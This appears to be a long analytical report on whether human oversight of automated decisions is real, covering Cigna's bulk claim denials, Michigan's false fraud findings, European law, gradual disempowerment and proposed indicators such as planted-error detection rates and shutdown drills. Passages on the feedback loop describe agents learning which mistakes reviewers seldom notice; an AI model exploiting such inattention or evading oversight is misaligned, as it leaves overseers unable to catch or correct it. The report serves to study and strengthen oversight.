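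A short review time doesn't prove that a decision was wrong. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, had a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency, and Cigna refused to pay, saying the test wasn't "medically necessary". His was one of about 60,000 refusals that one medical director signed in a month. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no previously documented deficiency, although the purpose of the test was to document one. An outside reviewer then examined his medical record and overturned the decision, so by that reviewer's judgement the doctor who cited the records was as wrong as the one who signed in bulk.

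Many of the unread refusals may have been correct. Alan Muney, the former paediatrician who developed PxDx, told ProPublica that it let Cigna cheaply identify claims it had a right to deny. *ProPublica Report on Bulk Medical Claim Denials Misses the Mark*, in the trade publication RACmonitor, objects that ProPublica's story left out the diagnoses van Terheyden's doctor had submitted, so readers can't tell whether the first refusal followed Cigna's policy.

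Appeals don't show how often PxDx refusals were wrong. Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal one. A later ProPublica article reports that Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the chair of a congressional committee, pointed to an 80% success rate on appeal. But that figure came from a different process, in which Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans decide whether to authorise treatment in advance. Patients there appealed about one refusal in five, so successful appeals amounted to about 16% of all refusals. The refusals that weren't appealed went unexamined, and their error rate may differ because people with strong cases are presumably more likely to appeal. To estimate how often PxDx was wrong, independent doctors would have to reassess a random sample of the refused claims using the full records.

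### The question before the court

In July 2023, several patients sued Cigna in California. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) treated Cigna's refusals to pay separately from how it reached them. Judge Dale Drozd dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits because, according to Cigna's summary, the patients couldn't point to a plan term requiring payment. But he let some of them continue arguing that Cigna had broken its duty to them, since their plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. He also let two continue under California law, which allows only a licensed physician or another competent health professional to refuse care as medically unnecessary.

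Cigna had answered that its doctors made the decisions. Drozd rejected Cigna's reading of the plans, which would let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He added that doctors who spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each request couldn't even be providing oversight.

At that stage of a case, a judge has to assume that the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so Drozd didn't find that the doctors had failed to review anything. Three of the six patients lost the right to pursue these arguments because Cigna submitted evidence that PxDx had never handled their bills, and the patients offered no evidence in reply.

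In August 2026, the case was still more than a year from trial, which the court had set for 30 November 2027. In a *Joint Stipulation* (2026), the parties reported that Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents and that they were coordinating witness interviews with a similar lawsuit in Connecticut. They proposed 29 October 2026 as the date for the patients to ask to represent a wider class.

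### Michigan's fraud findings, checked again

Michigan decided tens of thousands of cases again, which Cigna's critics can't do from outside the company. In October 2013, the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced a system called MiDAS to find people who had claimed benefits dishonestly. According to the allegations summarised by the US Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), the software compared what claimants had reported with what employers had reported. It allegedly sometimes spread a person's earnings evenly over a three-month period, so someone who had earned everything before losing their job appeared to have been working while claiming benefits.

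The system then sent a multiple-choice questionnaire, often to an online account the person no longer checked. If the person did not answer within ten days, the system recorded a finding of fraud. The penalty could be four times the amount in question, and the state collected it by seizing tax refunds and wages.

The agency later reviewed its fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015. The engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum reported the results in 2018:

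| Who made the finding | Findings reviewed | Share that were wrong | Wrong findings (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,000 |
| The computer with some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |

Cases with human involvement had about half the error rate of those without it. This doesn't show that people corrected half of the computer's mistakes, because cases were not assigned to staff at random and those that reached them may have been stronger to begin with. Nearly half of the 22,589 fraud accusations in which people took some part were still wrong, and an audit that checked only for human involvement would have missed every one of those errors.

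Staff had several chances to prevent these errors. Before accusing anyone, they could have phoned the employer and asked which weeks the person had worked, which would have exposed the mistake about earnings. When a claimant didn't reply, they could have checked whether the claimant had opened the message, or sent a letter. Before the agency took any money, they could have asked what evidence there was that the claimant had meant to deceive, since an honest mistake isn't fraud.

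Nobody did these things for the 40,195 automatic findings, mainly because the agency had not assigned them to anyone. The software could turn a discrepancy into a finding without an employee's involvement, and it treated a person's failure to reply as proof. The lack of replies also kept the agency from noticing the errors. Some people first heard of the accusation when the state took their tax refund, after the deadline for an appeal had passed. A low number of appeals, like a low number of reverts in software, could then look like a sign of good decisions.

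The agency stopped issuing fully automatic fraud findings in 2015. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court held that the people affected could seek damages from the state for violating their right to due process. The state later agreed to a $20 million settlement.

### How European law tells a review from a signature

The most developed attempt to define real human involvement is in European law. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based *solely* on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows exceptions for contracts, consent and specific laws, mostly with a right to human intervention. The article covers any automated processing of personal data, so Cigna's distinction between matching codes and AI would not affect whether it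 applies.

Because Article 22 covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, an organisation might try to avoid it by adding a person who just clicks to approve. In guidelines revised in 2018, European data protection authorities said that an organisation can't escape the article by fabricating human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. If people routinely apply the machine's output without influencing the result, the decision is still solely automated. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied similar reasoning to Uber, which had deactivated drivers' accounts for suspected fraud. Uber said that its employees had reviewed the cases, but the court found that the company hadn't shown their role to be much more than symbolic.

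The EU Court of Justice extended Article 22 further in its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay loans. After a lender refused someone a loan, SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a score and that the lender had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Had the Court ruled otherwise, neither company would have been answerable under Article 22 for producing the score.

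The European Commission has proposed loosening the article. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, says the article is now a prohibition with limited exceptions and would stop being one under the proposal. EDRi reports in *The Digital Omnibus* that a draft compromise among member states left the change out.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to build a high-risk AI system so that the people assigned to oversee it can understand its limits, interpret and override its output, stop it, and "remain aware" of automation bias. For some systems that identify people from biometric data, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

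Requiring reviewers to be aware of automation bias is a weak safeguard. In Skitka's experiments, training reduced only one kind of error, and two people working together did no better than one. Requiring two people to confirm a decision separately may work better, because neither can rely on the other.

Article 14 does not apply yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a law firm's summary, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include decisions on public benefits and credit scoring. For AI in products that have their own safety rules, the date is August 2028, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. Regulation 2026/1744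 also relaxed a duty relevant to reviewers' training. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but now they only have to take measures to support that understanding.

Article 14 might not apply to a system like PxDx, since the Act isn't meant to cover software that only carries out rules written by people.

### Which standards data could test

None of these rules sets a minimum review time or detection rate, but several make claims about behaviour that an evaluator could check:

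| Legal standard | A possible test | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer has actual influence on the result (GDPR guidelines) | Plant wrong recommendations and count how many the reviewer overturns | The planted cases may be easier than real ones |
| The lender "draws strongly" on the score (SCHUFA) | Compare refusals just above and just below the score's cut-off | The lender may apply other rules at the same cut-off |
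| The reviewer is competent (GDPR guidelines) | Have reviewers decide known cases without the machine | Skill in a test doesn't show that they use it at work |
| The overseer can override or stop the system (AI Act) | Run a drill, and check whether managers let overrides stand | People may behave differently in a drill |
| The overseer remains aware of automation bias (AI Act) | Ask them, then see whether they follow bad advice | Awareness may not change what they do |
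| A licensed professional makes the refusal (California) | Log the time spent and the documents opened | Logs prove the absence of a review better than its presence |

The SCHUFA standard is the most interesting to test because it concerns whether the score causes the lender's decision. A lender whose decisions nearly always match the score may be following it, or may have reached the same view from the same facts. Applicants just above and just below a cut-off are nearly identical, so if refusals jump sharply there, the score is very probably determining the outcome. Researchers could make this comparison using existing records, without giving anyone a false score.

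The override rate, which is the easiest number to collect, has the same flaw as the approval rate for coding agents. (The time spent on each decision is also something a developer can monitor continuously.)

### Whether to require a human at all

Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, thinks rules of this kind can do more harm than having none. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and argued that they assume, against the evidence, that people can reliably catch an algorithm's mistakes. If they can't, requiring human oversight leaves a bad system unsafe. It also gives governments a reason to adopt systems they would otherwise have to reject, and lets agencies and vendors blame the employee at the end of the process when something goes wrong.

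Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and to show evidence that its planned human oversight works. The public or its representatives would then have to approve that justification before the agency could use the algorithm.

PxDx fits his argument. Cigna adopted the system more than a decade before ProPublica's report, despite rules requiring a doctor's involvement. A former executive recalled that people in the company thought it might fall into a "legal gray zone", but that the lawyers said it was fine.

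Green's claim about people's abilities is too broad, though, if it means that oversight never works. Airport screeners, for example, catch most of the fictional weapons in their tests. Whether a reviewer can catch errors depends on the task, the time and the information available, and Green's proposal is strongest as a requirement to measure this ability before relying on it. The public approval he wants could also become a formality if officials approve a long report without reading it.

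There is also a good case for keeping a named person responsible. Someone who has lost a benefit needs to reach a human who can consider facts the software has no field for and change the decision. Naming a person also leaves evidence, such as the doctor's signature on Van Terheyden's letter and the scorecards that listed refusals by doctor. The surviving claims in California rest on the promise that a medical director would decide. If the law and the plans had let software refuse claims alone, the patients would have had no such promise to enforce.

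But the person named must have the power to slow the work down. A medical director with 60,000 refusals to sign in a month can't review them, however conscientious they are. If they alone are held responsible, they become what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. The executives who decided that doctors would sign in batches had more control over the outcome than any doctor who signed, so the record should name them too.

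## What the cases share, and when deferring to a machine is reasonable

The six bodies of evidence cover very different kinds of work, so it helps to set them side by side.

| Case | Who defers | What researchers or auditors measured | Was there a right answer? | How a lapse would show | Could people take control back? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated cockpits | Pilots | Missed faults, and flying with the automation off | Yes | In a simulator test or an emergency | Yes, if they still had the skill and enough time |
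| Coding agents | Users who answer permission prompts | Share of planted dangerous commands refused | Yes | In a planted test, or when something breaks | Before the command ran, but often not afterwards |
| Expert analysis | Analysts who take an agent's advice | Effect of the agent's randomly assigned preferences | No | Only if someone varies the advice | Yes, by redoing the analysis |
| Colonoscopy | Endoscopists | How often they found adenomas with the AI off | Yes, but nobody sees the missed adenomas | In a lower rate without AI, or a later cancer | Probably, though nobody knows how quickly |
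| Code review | Developers | Human reviews, comments and reverts | Usually | When somebody finds the fault | Easily for one change, with difficulty for years of unread code |
| Claims and benefits | Doctors and agency staff | Time per file, and errors found on re-examination | Usually | In an appeal, a lawsuit or a re-examination | Partly, and often years later |

In most of these cases, the ordinary records showed no obvious problems. Users approved nearly everything, developers reverted few changes, few patients appealed, and the analysts' work was competent. Problems became apparent when somebody planted an error, randomised the advice, switched the machine off or reopened old files.

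It is less certain that a machine's good performance is the cause of people's inattention. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* argues that capability and oversight risk "rise together", because a better system leaves people less practice. But in Parasuraman's flight simulation, people also missed failures when the automation was consistently poor, and Cigna's process never required much attention from its doctors.

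### Different speeds, different remedies

In *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) distinguish attention, which comes and goes over minutes to hours, from competence, which fades over weeks to years. The paper is theoretical, and they call the evidence for lost competence "convergent rather than conclusive". If they are right, a break can get someone thinking like a decision-maker again without restoring their ability to decide well. They accept that people relearn a skill faster than they first learned it, but a pilot who has lost the skill of navigation would not have time to relearn it during an approach.

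A team loses the capacity to review all its output on the day that the work needs more hours of review than the team has. Rest and practice don't restore that capacity, so the team has to produce less, examine only a sample or find a check that a machine can do.

### The case for deferring

People who follow a system more reliable than they are will usually make better decisions, and it would be odd to call that a loss. Suppose an AI answers 95% of yes-or-no questions correctly, a person answers 80% correctly, and their errors are unrelated. They will disagree on about 23 of every 100 questions, and the AI will be right on about 19 of those and the person on about 4.

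| What the person does when they disagree | Correct answers out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Always follows the AI | 95 |
| Tosses a coin | 87.5 |
| Always trusts their own answer | 80 |
| Always spots which of the two is right | 99 |

Splitting the difference gives 7.5 fewer correct answers than deferring to the AI. To get more than 95 right, the person needs a warning sign that is nearly five times as likely to appear when the AI is wrong as when it is right (19 divided by 4 is 4.75). In *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025), the philosopher Benjamin Lange discusses the general form of this reasoning as the "track-record" argument.

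Losing a skill in the process may not matter either. Margondai and colleagues note that Socrates, in Plato's *Phaedrus*, warned that writing would make people forgetful, and that people later raised similar alarms about printing, calculators and search engines, but the collapse they feared didn't happen. They think AI is different because it can replace judgement, while a calculator replaced only arithmetic, and because companies often design it to keep people using it. The first difference seems more important, since people use judgement to decide whether to rely on a tool.

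Lange rejects the strongest version of the track-record argument, in which the AI's answer replaces the person's own reasons entirely. A doctor who drops her own reasoning in favour of an unexplained diagnosis has little left with which to notice a mistake. A record of success may also tempt her to assume that the AI has already considered everything she knows. Lange would have people treat the AI's answer as a strong reason to weigh with their own. They defer by default to a system of proven reliability, but withhold or reconsider their deference under any of four conditions. The examples here come from the cases above:

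| Condition in Lange | Example | What people need in order to notice it |
|---|---|---|
| The question lies outside the AI's validated domain | A polyp detector can't flag a polyp in a fold that the camera never reached | Knowledge of the AI's limits |
| The AI shows bias or recurring errors | Michigan's software kept accusing honest claimants of fraud | Someone who rechecks past decisions |
| A comparably reliable source disagrees | A second altimeter contradicts the first | A second source, and the habit of looking at it |
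| The person has reasons that the AI plausibly didn't consider | An employer knows which weeks a claimant worked | Time to ask, and the power to act on the answer |

Lange thought that few AI systems qualified for this kind of deference, although some narrow medical imaging tools came close. Accuracy is less of an obstacle now. According to the World Economic Forum, experts with doctorates score about 65% on a test of advanced science questions, while the leading model scores about 94%. But higher test scores don't meet Lange's other requirements, which are continuing checks on reliability and a way for users to notice when one of the four conditions applies.

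### "Oversight degrades the overseer"

Lange expects his rule to protect expertise, because people have to stay engaged to spot the exceptions. A rational person would stay engaged, but Mitchell and colleagues doubt that real people can keep it up, because they think overseeing an AI weakens the attention and skill it requires.

They also describe how the damage could reach later systems. Developers train models partly on people's reactions, and may count an approval as a success. A tired reviewer accepts a weak but smoothly written plan that an alert one would reject. Training on these approvals would reward confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which would make the next reviewer even less careful. This could happen without any developer intending it. Agents could similarly learn which mistakes people seldom notice.

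Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility rather than something they have observed. The closest test is somewhat reassuring. When Sharma and colleagues picked the answers that a preference model scored highest, the rate of disempowering answers barely changed. But they tested chat answers, not plans that an agent had submitted for approval.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent asks for permission to act, and that agents are improving too quickly for people to catch up. This reply is fair for individuals but underrates institutions. Aviation, for example, doesn't leave each pilot to adapt alone.

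According to Mitchell and colleagues, better explanations and logs help but don't fully solve the problem, because people need attention and skill to use them and a wrong explanation can mislead. Grigorev, for example, had found his agent's explanation logical.

The most ambitious objection is that well-aligned AI, meaning AI that reliably does what people want, will make oversight obsolete. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has demonstrated such alignment, and that training on human preferences can't be relied on to produce it if the people giving them have stopped checking the AI's output. They add that developers increasingly train models on feedback from other AI models, so human feedback has less power to correct them. That concern is real, but the same trend weakens the feedback loop they describe, because careless human approvals would also have less influence.

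### Where the disagreement lies

Lange's position is closer to that of Mitchell and colleagues than it first appears. Lange wants people to be able to withdraw their trust, and Mitchell and colleagues accept that machines can take over checks that don't need human judgement. They mainly disagree about whether people can still tell when a system has become unreliable.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) offers some evidence from a study that gave people 122 questions on which an AI had low confidence. The AI had answered only 46 of them correctly. Help that drew on the AI's top two answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on those 46 and made no significant difference on the other 76, so it was worth having on balance. But seeing the model's outputs directly led people to adopt its wrong answers more often than not, on questions where the system's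 designers needed an independent opinion.

The World Economic Forum article proposes asking whether the overseer could still do the job without the AI. The question is useful, but requiring a yes in every case would be too strict. A patient can sensibly rely on a surgeon without being able to operate, and a mathematician can rely on a proof checker without being able to find the proof. But somebody must be able to detect a failure, whether through their own skill, an independent instrument or regular audits. If everyone who could do so has lost the ability, each user's trust rests only on the system's past record.

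An organisation may have excellent reasons to trust a system's calculations but no reason to let it set its own goals by choosing what to calculate. The track-record argument works only where there is a record to consult, so it doesn't help the analysts decide whether to measure a farm's productivity by yield or by costs. People might keep control by choosing the goals and leaving the means to the machine, but goals and means are hard to separate. The choice of measure looked like a technical step, but it could determine whether the cooperative kept its advisory service.

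### When sensible choices add up

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, ask what happens when nearly everyone finds it sensible to hand work to AI. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and because these systems need people. About 60% of US economic output goes to paying for labour, and governments rely on taxpayers, and on soldiers and officials who can refuse an order. States that live on oil revenue need their citizens less, and can become less responsive to them. If AI did most of the work, the influence people have because they are needed would weaken everywhere.

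People can lose control over AI without anyone planning it. A company that insists on close human oversight may lose business to one that doesn't. Kulveit and colleagues stress that society can drift away from what people want even while each AI system follows its instructions. Fixing one problem can also cause problems elsewhere. If governments support people who no longer earn wages, those people come to depend on governments that no longer need their taxes.

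Nothing measured in the six cases was on this scale, so they can't confirm the argument. They do offer small examples of one step in it, the loss of signals that would normally prompt a correction. In Michigan, the lack of appeals could make the system look sound.

### Many users, one mistake

Deference also does more harm when many people rely on the same model. Suppose 1,000 employers each wrongly reject 5% of good applicants. If their errors are independent, a good applicant rejected by one employer will probably be accepted by the next. If they all use one model, every employer rejects the same 5%. No employer's error rate has changed, so none has a reason to investigate. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) credits Kleinberg and Raghavan with the formal result that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off.

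Buying from different companies may help less than expected. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the wrong options. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. Shared errors also make it less reliable to use one AI to check another, because a judge model that makes the same mistake marks the wrong answer correct.

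Such findings are easy to overstate. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three companies' models on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions, and describes the models as a "single oracle with noise". But it defines error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would therefore have perfectly correlated errors, whatever their reasons. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues more broadly that models agree "too much" only relative to some baseline, and that hard questions lead many models to err at once. The 33% baseline has a similar weakness, because one wrong option is often more plausible than the others.

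Spiro also looked for signs that the models' errors had spread to people on the forecasting site Metaculus, and found none. But the test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. These forecasters were also more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to defer to them. Both studies tested models that are now old.

### Objections to gradual disempowerment

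*Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, asks when humans were ever in control. It predicts that AI will be fairly decentralised, with many human owners and many checks and balances, and finds no real argument that AIs would collude against people. The argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* doesn't depend on collusion, because competition creates the pressure to hand control to AI. Decentralisation is a better objection, but it protects people less if the separate AIs make the same mistakes.

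*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* makes a stronger case. It grants that most people could lose influence, but argues that those who own the AI and run governments would keep theirs unless the AI were misaligned. The likely result would then be power concentrated among very few people, which is a different problem. The essay adds that handing decisions to aligned AI could be a very good outcome, and that a gradual problem leaves time to respond. Another essay, *gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, accepts the common reassurances that states can regulate economies and that culture can influence states. But it calls such reasoning a shell game because each reassurance depends on another system that is also coming to rely less on people.

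Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios include only the feedback that makes matters worse and leave out conflict and organised resistance, which have often redirected technologies. This is a good reason to doubt that any loss of control would be smooth. But people can resist, or respond in time, only if they notice what is happening and can still change it.

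*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost their influence and have no realistic way to restore it. It says that dependence doesn't necessarily lead to permanent disempowerment.

### A working test

Within a single team, too, deference becomes loss of control when a failure would go unnoticed or could not be reversed. When a question has no right answer, a failure can be a choice that the responsible person would have rejected after considering the alternatives.

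A developer who accepts an agent's code without reading every line is deferring, but hasn't lost control if tests or colleagues would catch a fault within days and restoring the old version takes a minute. Michigan's case fails the test because its process didn't catch the errors for almost two years, even though the state could repay the people it had wrongly accused. Grigorev's case also fails, because he noticed his mistake almost at once but couldn't undo it without Amazon's help.

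The person who notices a problem need not be the one who deferred, as long as they can get something done about it. People must also be able to stop relying on the AI, as well as undo its individual actions. A company may be able to undo any single decision its AI makes and still be unable to take the work back, because nobody there remembers how to do it.

The test doesn't settle whether giving up control was a mistake. A driver can't undo what an automatic emergency brake has done but may still be right to want one, because it reacts faster than a person and engineers can test it thoroughly beforehand. When people can't undo a system's actions, they need that kind of evidence before relying on it.

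## Indicators a developer can measure in deployment

Finding out whether people would notice an AI's failure and could reverse it requires measuring what they do while the AI is in use. Several published works cover parts of this. Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking whether review times fall while approvals stay constant, whether people disagree with the agent less often over time, and whether they ask for more information when the stakes rise. They also suggest planting known errors and having people regularly work without AI. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes 14 metrics for companies that use AI in their own AI research, some of which concern oversight, such as how researchers divide their time. For *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 experts about detecting loss of control from outside. They concluded that some cases require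 monitoring how people respond to an agent, which existing technical frameworks didn't cover.

The indicators below draw on this work and on evidence from cockpits, clinics, claims offices and coding tools. They are a proposal that nobody has tested as a set.

### Noticing a bad output

Planted tests measure most directly whether people notice errors:

**detection rate = planted bad items refused / planted bad items shown**

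**false rejection rate = good items refused / good items reviewed**

Measuring the second rate requires a colleague to recheck the refused items and count those that were fine. The developer can divide that count by the total number of ordinary items, since nearly all of them are good. *Human review*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator (the ICO), recommends logging every case in which a reviewer overrides the AI, along with the reason. These logs make the recheck easier. The guidance also suggests "mystery shopping", in which an organisation gives reviewers deliberately misleading information to see whether their input is meaningful.

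The score depends largely on which errors the evaluator plants. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people who knew Python six tasks each with a coding agent. In two of the six, the agent's code contained a defect that passed the automatic checks. Participants fixed only 28 of 71 of these defects (39%), although the instructions had warned them that the checks covered only basic functionality. When the checks failed visibly, participants readily identified the problem. An evaluator should therefore plant errors that pass the automatic checks, because otherwise the test will mostly measure how well the checks catch errors.

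Large errors are also easier to catch. In *EduPanel* (2026), a study of an AI system that rates teaching videos, experts caught 44% of planted errors overall, 29% of the smallest and 55% of the largest. They also objected to 10% of correct ratings. An organisation could raise its detection rate by planting larger errors, without its reviewers improving, so it needs to keep the mix of error sizes the same each quarter.

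Review time is cheaper to collect, because the software can record when a request appears and when somebody answers it:

**rushed approvals = approvals given in less than the minimum reading time / all approvals**

The minimum review time should come from the organisation's own careful reviewers. If they still catch planted errors at two seconds a line but no faster, a 60-line change needs at least two minutes. As with insurance claims, a very short time is better evidence than a long one. Dissanayake's participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they caught the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those in which they missed it. They must have spent some of the extra time fixing the defect, so the gap exaggerates how much longer they spent looking.

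Review coverage is harder to measure, because it means establishing what somebody examined. View logs can give an upper estimate:

**review coverage ≤ output that somebody had open for the minimum reading time / all output**

Measuring review coverage by lines rather than by changes prevents a hundred trivial edits from hiding one huge edit that nobody read. The organisation should also report coverage separately for risky output, such as code that handles payments.

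Accuracy alone doesn't show how much human review a system needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. A company that switched from the second to the first and kept reviewing the same share of its work would fall short of 76%. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* calls the difference between the oversight a process needs and the oversight it gets the "oversight gap".

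### Understanding a decision

Where a decision has no single right answer, an evaluator can measure how far the AI's recommendation changes what people choose. Randomising the recommendation, as Herdagdelen and colleagues did, works well in a trial. In live work, it would mean paying for advice and then receiving some of it by coin flip. A gentler method is to withhold the recommendation on a random share of decisions until the person has recorded a choice:

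**effect of the recommendation = agreement when the person sees it first − agreement when the person chooses first**

A developer can measure deference by having people record their own view before seeing the AI's recommendation for some decisions, and showing them the recommendation first for others. The software logs the recommendation in both cases. If people agree with it 85% of the time when they see it first and 60% when they don't, seeing it first raised the agreement rate by 25 percentage points. Mitchell and colleagues already recommend having people commit to a view first to keep them from anchoring on the agent's answer, and doing this for only some decisions also provides a comparison group.

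A large effect doesn't show that the AI made the decisions worse. To check this, the organisation should also compare the two groups' accuracy on decisions that turn out to have a right answer. The measured effect will be too low if people whose screen hides the recommendation ask another chatbot.

To check whether reviewers understood what they approved, a colleague can pick a few approvals at random and question the reviewer about an hour later:

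**explained approvals = sampled approvals that the reviewer can explain without AI / approvals sampled**

This is a small version of the comprehension audits that Bodkin and colleagues propose for AI research. People being audited may use software to find and display their work but not to generate answers, and auditors ask follow-up questions to expose rehearsed answers. A team can pass if each important part is understood by at least one person. For a single approval, the reviewer could be asked what the action would change, what could go wrong and how to undo it. The reviewer should also give the best reason for refusing, since most of the analysts in Herdagdelen's study justified their choices with arguments the agent had supplied.

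The one-hour delay is a guess. It should be long enough that reviewers can't just repeat what was on the screen, but short enough that ordinary forgetting doesn't cause most of the failures. Two people should independently grade some of the same answers, because frequent disagreement would mean that the score depends on who grades it.

Unaided performance shows whether people still have the skill to judge the AI's work. As with endoscopists, the indicator is the change in people's scores with the AI off, minus the change in a comparison group. Lack of effort can also lower scores, and practice at the test can raise them. Skill seems to help people oversee an agent. In Dissanayake's study, self-rated beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though the study had only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI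 agents made no detectable difference, which suggests that using an agent every day doesn't replace knowing how to program.

### Stopping the agent

Passi and Singh observe that a pause button doesn't help unless the user can tell what the agent has done and when to pause it. A drill that begins with "please stop the agent" tests only the button. In a better drill, an agent working in a harmless copy of the system starts doing something clearly outside its task, and the evaluator waits to see what happens:

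**time to halt = time when the agent stops − time when it leaves its task**

The evaluator should also record when somebody first notices the problem, because slow noticing and slow stopping need different fixes. Multiplying the time to halt by the agent's speed gives a rough idea of the possible damage. For example, an agent that takes 15 actions a minute will take 60 actions if the team needs four minutes to stop it.

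*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* advises developers to build shutdown controls outside the agent's own reasoning, so that the agent can't interfere with them. The developer can test these controls itself, but only the organisation using the agent can find out, by running drills, whether its staff respond. Drills held during normal working hours with all staff present will overstate how well they respond, so some should happen at night or when the person who knows the system best is on holiday.

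The developer can also count how often people have given up the chance to stop an action before it runs:

**approvals off = sessions that run without human approval / all sessions**

How often people appear to skip approval depends heavily on the denominator. Anthropic reported that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks bypassed, and that 62% of users had at some point either bypassed them or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Neither figure measures how many dangerous actions ran without approval, so the best indicator would count consequential actions instead of sessions. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* suggests that organisations keep a list of what AI systems may do at each level of human approval, which would help define those actions.

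A high share of sessions with approvals off isn't necessarily bad, because the agent may be working on an isolated machine or an automatic reviewer may have replaced the prompts. The developer should report sessions with an automatic reviewer separately from those with no review. Oversight can also be weak when the share is low, because people can leave the prompts on and approve everything.

### Reversing what the agent did

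The same drill can continue after the agent stops. Somebody now has to restore the system:

**time to undo = time when tests confirm the restoration − time when the agent stopped**

**unrecovered share = effects still in place afterwards / effects the agent caused**

The second measure matters because restoring a system may not undo all of an agent's effects, as *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* notes. A backup can bring back a deleted customer list but can't recall an email the agent sent to everyone on it. The evaluator therefore needs a complete list of what the agent did in the drill, including any effects outside the system.

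The Singapore report describes a proposal for "undo stacks", which group an agent's actions so that people can reverse them together. It assigns responsibility for reversing an agent's effects to whoever controls the environment where the agent runs. This may be a cloud provider, such as the one whose help Grigorev needed. A drill without the provider will then miss a likely source of delay.

### Which indicators have the best evidence

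The ranking below depends on how well studies have shown that each number measures what it should.

| Indicator | Strength of evidence | Who can collect it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detection and false rejection rates | Strong. Airports use planted tests routinely, and several experiments with AI have used them | Deploying organisation or outside auditor, with the developer's tools |
| 2. Effect of the recommendation | Fairly strong. A randomised trial found a very large effect, but with one task and 50 people | Developer builds the switch; organisation or auditor runs the test |
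| 3. Unaided performance | Fairly strong as a measure of current skill, weak on how fast skill fades | Deploying organisation or professional body |
| 4. Rushed approvals | Moderate. Very short times rule out a real review, but long ones prove little | Developer or deploying organisation |
| 5. Review coverage | Moderate. The arithmetic is sound, but logs can't show what somebody read | Deploying organisation |
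| 6. Time to halt and undo | Limited. Drills test the right abilities, but the evidence from AI agents comes mainly from accidents | Deploying organisation, with an auditor watching |
| 7. Approvals off | Limited. Easy to count, hard to interpret | Developer |
| 8. Explained approvals | Weak. Nobody knows yet whether graders would agree | Outside auditor, or colleagues from another team |

On its own, a developer can collect mainly the fourth and seventh indicators, plus whatever it learns by hiring testers. This is a serious limitation, because the best-supported indicators require access to people at work. The developer may help most by building two features into the product, planted tests and a switch that withholds recommendations, so that customers don't each have to invent their own.

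### Leading and lagging indicators

These are all meant to be leading indicators, which change before any harm occurs. Reverts, incidents, complaints and successful appeals are lagging indicators, because they appear only after somebody has noticed that something went wrong.

Serious incidents are also too rare for a single team to use as a warning. If a team has averaged one every two years and its oversight worsens enough to double that rate, it still has about a 61% chance of getting through the next six months without one.

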